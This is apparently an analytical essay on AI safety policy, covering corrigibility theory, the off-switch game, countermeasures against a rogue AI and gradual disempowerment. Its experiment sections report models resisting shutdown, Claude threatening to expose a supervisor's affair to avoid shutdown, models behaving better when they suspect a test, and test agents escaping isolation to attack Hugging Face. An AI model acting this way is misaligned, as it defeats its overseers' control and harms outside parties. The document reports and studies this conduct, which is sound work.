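**Lost benefits.** Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, every year of delay will cost many lives. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. Suppose, very generously to this objection, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, and suppose that an AI takeover would kill everyone. A one-year delay would then save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of a takeover by more than:

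60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

People who put the risk at 10% or more could easily believe that a well-used year would do this, but people who put it far below 1% could not. The calculation leaves out future generations, whom a takeover could also harm, and it assumes that people use the year to make AI safer. During a slowdown, companies could still apply existing models to medicine while they waited to build more powerful ones.

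Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models usually lead Chinese ones by at most six to 12 months. A six-week delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, so the United States couldn't repeat it many times without losing the lead or reaching an agreement with China. He proposes slowing China down too, by restricting its access to chips and chipmaking equipment and by protecting American models from theft.

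Cutting off China's chip supply could preserve the US lead, but it may also make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the United States mainly wants to stay ahead if it restricts their chips while calling for restraint. The Soviet Union had a similar suspicion about the Baruch Plan. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei cites fear of rivals, AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, so his answer would show whether fear of rivals is his real reason for opposing a pause.

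Racing to stay ahead of a rival makes most sense if the winner can control what it builds. If nobody can yet control a superintelligence, beating China to it by six months would gain the United States very little. The same reasoning applies to companies. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safer practices, but Zvi replies that Anthropic's position near the front also encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

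**Concentrated power.** Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei doesn't say how to keep regulators honest once they can switch AI off. He also thinks rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from newcomers. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary from Hot Air, argues that the evaluators would come from a network of groups with ties to Anthropic's founders and investors. In October 2025, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to suit the companies it should restrain. Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their concern.

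People can sincerely favour rules that happen to help them, so it is better to look at whom each rule would burden. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would burden the leading company most and give its competitors time to catch up. The objection applies better to embedded evaluators. If only a few organisations are qualified, and most have ties to one company, its competitors have good reason not to trust them. Governments could choose evaluators from several countries and publish their findings, and companies could have a right to appeal against a decision to block a model. A regulator could still be corrupted, but an unregulated race can also concentrate power, since its winner might end up with far more capable AI than anyone else. Altman has said he worries about a few companies controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI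 could be centered* (2026).

Some critics reject the premise that AI needs special restraint. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a tool whose effects will spread over decades, as electricity's did. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. Such measures could leave a few licensed companies in charge of a technology that everyone needs. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to accidents and misuse.

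This is a good argument against giving one authority permanent control of all AI, but a weaker one against the milder proposals. Embedded evaluators and published incident reports would reduce uncertainty, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, and if AI proved to be a normal technology, a 90-day wait would have cost companies some money and made the public wait a little longer. A ban on superintelligence is harder to defend on these grounds, because if the critics were right, it would be difficult to tell which ordinary improvements the ban covered.

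## Whether an AI would let itself be corrected or switched off

Amodei's waiting periods and Buterin's emergency brake both rely on an AI system stopping when the people in charge decide to stop it. Ordinary software does this, but an agent that can write commands, copy files and send messages might interfere, depending on how its developers trained it.

### What corrigibility requires

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, starts from the definition that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. It has four parts:

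- The system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't deceive or manipulate them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break.
- It keeps the programmers able to correct it as it develops.

A system that obeyed every order to stop could still talk its programmers out of giving one.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley works with a narrower version. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He has proved that, under certain assumptions, these aims conflict. Suppose people will press the button with probability g if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can reduce this to f. By the agent's own standards, carrying on is worth c and shutting down is worth s. Interfering with the button then gains it:

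(g − f) × (c − s)

If g is 10%, f is 1%, c is 100 and s is 0, the agent gains 9 by interfering. If shutting down is worth more to it than carrying on, it does better by pressing the button itself. It leaves the button alone only if shutting down and carrying on are worth exactly the same to it.

An engineer could try to make the agent value shutting down as much as staying on by giving it a bonus for shutting down. Soares and his colleagues studied designs of this general kind. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that these designs could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent agent has no reason to protect the switch, so it fails the third part of the definition.

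Thornley's proof assumes that the agent cares about results and not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Thorstad questions this with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog would still rather eat it, but it has a different preference when its owner has told it not to. An AI might similarly accept an order to stop even though it would achieve more by carrying on. Developers would have to instil that preference firmly enough to hold in situations they hadn't thought of.

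People also disagree about what a corrigible AI should do. Thornley's agent never tries to bring about its own shutdown, but Thorstad drops this requirement because people might want an AI to ask to be stopped if its actions were leading to a catastrophe. An AI that stopped for anyone who asked would stop for a burglar, and an AI flying a plane shouldn't switch itself off in mid-air. A ban on manipulation is hard to state precisely, since useful advice also changes what people decide.

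### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues, who include Stuart Russell, gave an agent a reason to want a human's judgement, rather than adding a rule about shutdown to an agent with fixed goals. Their model is a game between a human and a robot that wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It has three choices. It can act without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. A human who knows U and chooses well will then allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative, so she gets max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0.

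Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two choices, and it is better if the robot thinks the action might help or do harm. This resembles a well-known theorem about information. For example, a free medical test can't make a sensible patient worse off on average, because she can ignore the result.

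Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking is worth:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Waiting for a perfect judge is worth:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The extra 4 comes from the one time in five that the human prevents a loss of 20.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

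0.8 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × 20 × p = 8 − 12p

This is more than 4 only when p is below 1/3. If she errs more often than that, the robot serves her better by ignoring her. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

They also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means worse judgement. If β is 10, she wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, still more than acting alone.

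The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it becomes more certain that the action is harmless. Let q be the chance that the action is harmful. Acting is worth 10 − 30q and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 10 − 10q, so the robot gains 20q by waiting. If the judge errs with probability p, the robot gains by waiting only if p is less than 2q/(1 + q).

| Chance that the action is harmful | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
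|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the robot should overrule anyone who makes more than about two mistakes in a thousand decisions, which would include nearly everybody. A completely certain robot should defer only to a human who never makes mistakes. This would do no harm if the robot were always right when it was sure. But people most need an off switch when a machine is sure and wrong, and the robot's incentive to defer fails in that case.

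### What the game leaves out

In the game, the robot values the human's decision only as evidence about U. An AI that could predict her decision would learn nothing by asking. Some writers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an AI has learned everything it can from people, it has no reason to defer to them, even if it is still unsure what they want.

What an AI has learned may also be wrong. In 2018 Ryan Carey described cases in which a programmer's error removes a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the programmers forget to tell a household robot that people might care about privacy. When its owner switches it off for filming a visitor, the robot has no way to work out why. It might decide that she is bad at judging its actions and pay less attention to the switch next time.

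Humans also don't usually know everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) takes this into account and finds that an AI should sometimes avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. For example, an AI controlling a dam might detect a crack that will soon make the dam burst, and prepare to open the gates, which would flood some fields. An engineer who saw only the coming flood would switch the AI off, so it would help her more by opening the gates before she could, though an AI with bad aims could give the same explanation afterwards.

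*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls two of the original assumptions unrealistic, namely that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve and that human error follows the formula given above. It works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that five statistics are enough to determine that choice. In this more general model, the robot still defers only if its own uncertainty and the human's judgement justify it.

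The most serious difficulty is that the robot in the game starts out wanting what is best for the human, and nobody knows how to train that goal into a model dependably. If training instead produced a model that cared about high scores, the model could be very unsure what people wanted and still have no reason to let them switch it off. The game is therefore more useful as a description of what engineers should aim for than as a prediction about the models they have.

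### Experiments with shutdown

In the most thorough study Thorstad found, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether 13 leading models would let themselves be shut down. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer further problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

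These models had conflicting instructions, because they had been told to finish the problems but not that shutting down mattered more. Schlatter and his colleagues therefore added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

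Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that ambiguity explained the remaining resistance. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that they were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. This result is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, because a model with such a drive should have resisted more when told it would be deleted.

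Ambiguity probably accounts for most of what Schlatter's team saw, but orders to stop may be ambiguous in real use too. An order will often interrupt something the AI was told to finish, and people in an emergency may not word it carefully. A small failure rate also matters more when there are many agents. If each of 100 agents independently has a 2% chance of carrying on after an order to stop, the chance that all of them stop is only 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰).

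Thorstad adds that the task was harmless, that one study of one task can't support broad conclusions, and that most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models. The last point holds for resistance after a clear instruction, but in the first version of the test, the three most capable models all usually resisted. All three came out in 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the rates are a poor guide to what frontier models would do now.

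In a better-known experiment in 2025, Aengus Lynch and his colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had asked it to protect itself, so a conflict between instructions explains this behaviour less well than it explains the maths test.

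The researchers had arranged for the model to find both a threat and a means of blackmail, which rarely come together in ordinary work. Even Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, says in Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that models have tried to avoid shutdown in "somewhat contrived lab conditions". But Lynch's team reported that Claude resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If that pattern is common, tests that models can recognise will make them look safer than they are.

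None of these results shows that an AI would resist shutdown in order to carry out a catastrophe. Thorstad thinks anyone who argues that it would has to say more about the AI's goals, since an AI that cared at all about human welfare would have its own reasons to stop. He also warns that some proposed ways to guarantee shutdown make models much worse at their work, and developers would need good evidence of resistance before accepting that loss. The evidence so far justifies testing every new frontier model for resistance, which takes very few resources, but it is too limited to show how much performance developers should give up.

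### How long it took to notice the Hugging Face attack

An off switch is also useless until someone knows they need it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI moved to contain its agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when it found that a swarm of them had probably carried it out.

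OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents as the likely attackers, and by then the victim had told the public. In that time, a program that copied itself once a day, and whose copies did the same, would grow to 512 copies if it had enough computers.

METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Looking through all the messages and files at 10 seconds each would take one person 194 hours, nearly five working weeks. Companies will have to use other AI systems for most of this reading, and those systems need to be trustworthy too.

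METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked. According to BetaKit, Christiano told reporters that this and similar incidents had done "very small-scale harms", but that more powerful systems doing the same kind of thing might cause irreversible ones. In his introduction to the lectures he and Christiano published, Rob Wiblin says the attack went almost the way an attempted takeover would. The main differences, he says, were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

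People disagree about how easily a stronger model would close those large gaps. Christiano thinks humanity could struggle to recover from a similar incident involving a model several generations more advanced, because the company might not be able to afford to undo the damage. Zvi accepts this but expects many people to reject it, and lists several ways such an incident could end well. The AI might secure its high score and lose interest in controlling anything else, it might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time to reverse the damage.

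The last of these depends on how well companies watch their own systems. In an interview, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that the industry's risk assessment and governance were "probably not mature enough to notice" when things start to go wrong. July's events support his concern about noticing problems, but it is encouraging that OpenAI acted once it knew and later paused some of its training. The agents were also easier to stop than a more dangerous system might be, because a company can usually cut off the computers on which it runs its own tests.

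### Stopping an AI that has got out

An AI running on other people's computers would be harder to stop, but it would still need hardware. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each copy would need about three chips. Few people have these at home. The chips would mostly be in data centres, whose owners can disconnect a machine once they know what it is running.

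Smaller models need less computing power. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a research prototype of a computer virus that runs open-weight models on the machines it infects. Even simple viruses can be very hard to eradicate. The Conficker worm, which had no intelligence, infected millions of computers after it appeared in 2008. Hundreds of thousands still carried it years later, although security companies understood it well.

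RAND, an American policy research organisation, has studied the extreme case of an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. It leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer expects these to be an important part of any real plan, but they don't reach far enough on their own.

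**Electromagnetic pulses.** The United States could explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out a pulse that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would produce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce this about tenfold, and large data centres may well have that kind of protection. Each explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would therefore take:

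15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back. The pulses would also damage the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and the AI might recover before people did if it had backups or shielded robots. Vermeer doubts that this would ever be a good option.

Shutting down the internet could keep an AI from spreading and stop its copies from coordinating, though it wouldn't destroy the AI. The easiest target may be the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of this system, nine based in the United States and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers store copies of the system's records, so lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI might not need the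 system at all.

Governments could also order the largest network companies to stop directing traffic, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the network would be even harder. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would suffer immediately, and people would then have to find and remove the AI without using the internet.

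People could try to stop a rogue AI by releasing narrow AI programs that spread to the same computers. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Both ideas are speculative, and people might lose control of a program designed to spread by itself.

Vermeer concludes that none of today's technical options is likely to work reliably, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. His scenario assumes an AI that can keep itself running without human maintainers, which no known AI can do. The local measures he sets aside might be enough against a system that still needed people to repair its machines and pay for its electricity.

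Some people hope to make society harder to attack instead. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure even from a hostile superintelligence. The same protection would also work against a government or company that tried to seize power with an obedient AI. The idea is close to Buterin's d/acc, and both are vulnerable if the AIs that design the defences can't be trusted.

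### Whether people would follow the order

All of these measures need many people to act together, and an AI could make that difficult without attacking any machines. Gibbs reported that Christiano thinks people might not know whom to blame if a government tried to shut AI down. Some might have good reason to suspect that officials were using the emergency to seize control of the country's computers, and an AI trying to keep running could encourage that suspicion. It would only have to persuade enough engineers, judges and network operators to wait for more information.

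Emergencies can produce this kind of confusion even when nobody is trying to cause it. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. Officials learned within minutes that the warning was false, but they took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. They had no message ready to cancel a false alarm.

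Governments might also not know who or what they were fighting. In July, OpenAI was slow to recognise even its own agents. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to establish who was behind the attack to shape an international response. An attack by an escaped AI and an attack by a foreign government using AI could look alike at first, and mistaking either for the other could be disastrous.

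Governments can prepare for some of this by deciding who has the authority to order a shutdown, giving data centres a way to confirm that an order is genuine, and agreeing with other countries on how to warn each other before acting. Shutdown drills would help too, but a realistic one would interrupt service to paying customers, so cloud companies are unlikely to hold one unless a government requires it or pays for it.

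## How control could pass to AI without a conflict

People might never order a shutdown if they had come to depend on the AI for things they couldn't do without. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI rebelling or wanting power. Humans would lose influence step by step as institutions came to rely on AI instead of people.

### Why institutions have served people

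Economies, states and cultures mostly give people some of what they want, partly because people vote, strike or boycott companies. The fact that these institutions have never been able to work without people is a less visible influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more.

In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of all spending on goods and services, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did the work, the money would go to the AI's owners, and companies would have less reason to make things for everyone else. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved on to other jobs, but AI might eventually do those jobs too.

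In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them. The early rise could look like good news, and a government that relied on wages as a warning sign would notice the problem late.

States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and run offices, which is one reason they built schools and extended political rights. Even dictators need obedient police. In October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 protesters march instead of shooting at them, and East Germany's leader resigned nine days later. Automated police might have fired. Kulveit and colleagues also point to "rentier states", which are funded by sources such as oil instead of by taxing their citizens, and can more easily ignore them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might be similar.

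Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. AI systems can now write and pass on ideas too, so a harmful idea might outlast the people it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and people could then easily get other companies' models to behave like Sydney.

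### How one loss leads to another

These institutions can keep each other in check, since governments regulate companies and voters replace governments, but their influence on each other can also make things worse. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public opinion. A company that grew rich by replacing workers with AI could likewise lobby against limits on AI, then use the resulting profits to lobby more.

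If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but the people who used to fund the state would then depend on it. Today a government that mistreats a productive region risks losing revenue. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, it could punish the region by cutting its payments without losing revenue.

### Decisions go to whoever decides best

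AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* reaches a similar conclusion more simply. If AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people will let it make the decisions where competence matters. Once it makes most of those decisions, humans no longer control the future.

For example, suppose that a bank's loan officer judges 90% of applications correctly and an AI judges 99% correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

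- officer right, AI wrong: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9% of applications
- AI right, officer wrong: 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% of applications

When the AI and the bank's officer disagree, the AI is right 11 times out of 12. Unless the officer can tell which cases the AI gets wrong, the bank does better by taking away her power to overrule it.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, makes the same point about whole companies in *The Silent Consensus*. If an AI can run a business better than people can, and human involvement only slows it down, the owners have a strong reason to let the AI run it. Each decision to delegate can make sense even if these decisions together leave people without authority over much of civilisation. He adds that this could happen even if researchers made extraordinary progress on alignment.

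AI Impacts' main counterargument is that people already own software that far outperforms them at particular tasks, and it hasn't disempowered them. A navigation app chooses better routes than most drivers, but the driver still chooses the destination. The argument holds while people can tell whether the software has done what they wanted. It is less reassuring if they also rely on AI to recommend goals and to report whether those goals were met.

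### A tax ministry that can't go back

Suppose a tax ministry starts using an AI to assess tax returns, and at first its officers check every assessment. Each check costs $20 and catches any error, and an uncaught error costs $1,000, so checking saves money only while the AI gets more than 2% of returns wrong. Once the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the ministry is spending $20 on each check to save an average of $5, so it stops checking most returns. Smith expects human checking of AI-written software to become uneconomical in much the same way.

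The ministry also stops hiring, and 10% of its officers leave each year. Meanwhile, the AI helps to draft tax rules. Complicated rules are very easy for the AI to apply, so they multiply, and the number of officers needed to do the work by hand grows by 5% a year.

The ministry could still go back by retraining people. If each officer can train one recruit a year, and recruits can then train others, the staff can double every year:

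years to rebuild = log₂(officers needed / officers left)

| Years since the ministry stopped hiring | Officers left | Officers needed | Years to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 7,300 | 11,600 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 5,300 | 13,400 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 3,900 | 15,500 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2,800 | 18,000 | 2.7 |

If the government can borrow enough to get by for two years without most of its tax revenue, it can afford to switch the AI off only for about the first nine years. After that, the off switch still works, but using it would leave the state unable to pay for pensions, hospitals or police. Nothing dramatic happens in the ninth year, and the minister still signs every document. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, warns that a "human in the loop" may stay legally responsible while having little real control.

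These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two possible safeguards. If the ministry kept its rules as simple as they were at the start, the limit would come after about 13 years instead of nine. If it also always kept 2,500 trained officers, the limit would never come, but it would have to pay them for work that an AI could do more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues see this difficulty in most measures that limit AI's influence, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions. The more a safeguard costs, the more reason people have to get round it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't.

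The ministry could also buy an AI from another company. This would protect it from a supplier that raised prices or threatened to withdraw, but an AI would still make the decisions. Officials might also need another AI to judge whether the new one was any good.

Governments already worry about depending on a supplier. The US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* says the government was wrong to threaten Anthropic's business, but accepts that a military can't safely rely on something a private company can switch off. It adds that contractors can still remove AI from their products, but may be unable to once AI writes and maintains most of their code. If the government then made technology companies choose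 between AI and their military contracts, many might keep the AI.

British miners who went on strike in 1974 had power because the country needed coal. An AI could have that kind of power in a society that depended on AI. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, Stock imagines a superintelligence that spends a century making itself indispensable and then turns itself off, leaving the world dark. He doesn't believe in such doomsday stories. But people who knew that an AI's failure would be a disaster might hesitate to interfere with it, even if it had never threatened anyone.

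### Votes, property and law

People could keep some power even if nobody needed their work. Most pensioners in rich democracies have stopped working, but they still have a great deal of influence because they vote. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, so income that doesn't come from people's work doesn't automatically destroy democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army.

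Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but matter less. Politicians could depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens would need an AI's help to understand and use their legal rights.

Owning shares in AI companies would let people benefit from growth, but they could still lose influence. Suppose people direct 95% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct 5%, and that human spending grows by 3% a year and AI spending by 30%. AI spending catches up after about 13 years, even though people are then spending about 45% more than at the start. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that English landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to the new industrialists. However, the landowners mostly stayed comfortable, and other people took their place, so the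 example is stronger evidence that property owners can lose power than that they end up destitute.

### AI that works for its user

If developers solve alignment, everyone could have a loyal AI that reads new laws, negotiates on their behalf and warns them when they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their own proposals. These delegates may be the best answer to their argument, because gradual disempowerment depends on people failing to act together, and millions of loyal assistants could help them agree.

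But companies and governments would also have loyal AIs, and could afford to run many more of them. An AI that faithfully helped a company lobby against its workers would be aligned with the company. People would also need to know that their own assistants were loyal. Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, compares people to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. A dishonest candidate could do as well in the interview as an honest one.

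### How much firms use AI so far

Most firms are still a long way from the tax ministry's position. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share is higher in large firms and has been rising. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted six-survey averages of the bureau's figures. By early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, up from about 30% in February, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four employees.

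Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. Part of the gap is probably due to which firms each survey reached. The Census Bureau's main figure also gives a corner shop the same weight as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the bureau's data, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

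Few firms rely heavily on AI. In that study, 57% of users applied it in three or fewer business functions. North Carolina firms with AI used it to supplement employees' work about four times as often as to replace tasks, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

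The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 former participants in its small-business programme. Although 86% used AI, only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. But more of them were using it to help with decisions. The share of AI users who used it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

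These figures are good evidence that control hasn't already passed to AI through ordinary business. They are less useful for judging how hard it would be to reverse course later, because using AI is different from depending on it. An office that uses AI only for payroll may depend on it because nobody left there can run the payroll, while one that uses AI all day may manage well without it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems. It would also help to know how long each firm could operate without AI.

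*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep improving while people lose power. AI companies need investors, customers and reliable governments, so a collapsing society might stop improving its AI. This objection is stronger against forecasts of collapse than against forecasts in which people grow richer while losing influence, because a prosperous society could keep paying for better AI.

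### If no AI ever sought power

Ball argues that humans collectively have primacy today, even though nobody directs the world from the top, and that no other species seriously competes with them for resources. He is replying to people who would say that humans have nothing to lose because nobody controls the world. Humans could lose that primacy without an AI becoming the apex species, because becoming the apex species requires systems that would keep pursuing their goals even if the people who built them objected.

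The tax ministry's AI isn't pursuing anything against the minister's wishes and would stop if she told it to, but stopping it would do too much harm for her to give the order. If every institution were in this position, humans would no longer be the apex species in practice, and nothing else would have clearly taken their place. Humans could still regain control if they accepted enough hardship, and an obedient AI could help by training new officers.

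Humans would find it harder to regain control if AI systems were following standing instructions that nobody had the authority or access to change. A trust can similarly bind a family for decades after its founder has died. If AI systems ran most companies and governments under such instructions, they would keep following them even if everyone objected, and could meet the definition of an apex species without having sought power.

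### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026 this became a public argument between AI companies. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, who said some employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. These employees reportedly reasoned that if an AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational or even unethical. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

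Executives at rival companies had already criticised the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Ball told Mills that people who work on AI safety very commonly expect a handover, though many of them don't think it would be good.

Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called turning over government to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always claimed it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination to get such decisions. He thinks the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

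Amodei treats delegating tasks differently. Letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program could save lives, but he thinks some tasks may need limits because of lost jobs or because people can't trust the AI's work. People may also prefer to do some things themselves. He doesn't want any single authority to decide all these cases. He added that his rivals sell much the same products as Anthropic while repeating slogans about human control. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with this criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

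Mills lists earlier remarks that make Amodei's position seem less consistent. In February, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. The first remark fits his distinction if it refers to tasks such as driving. The second is harder to reconcile with it, because deciding who gets what is a large part of government, though he presented that economy as only one possibility.

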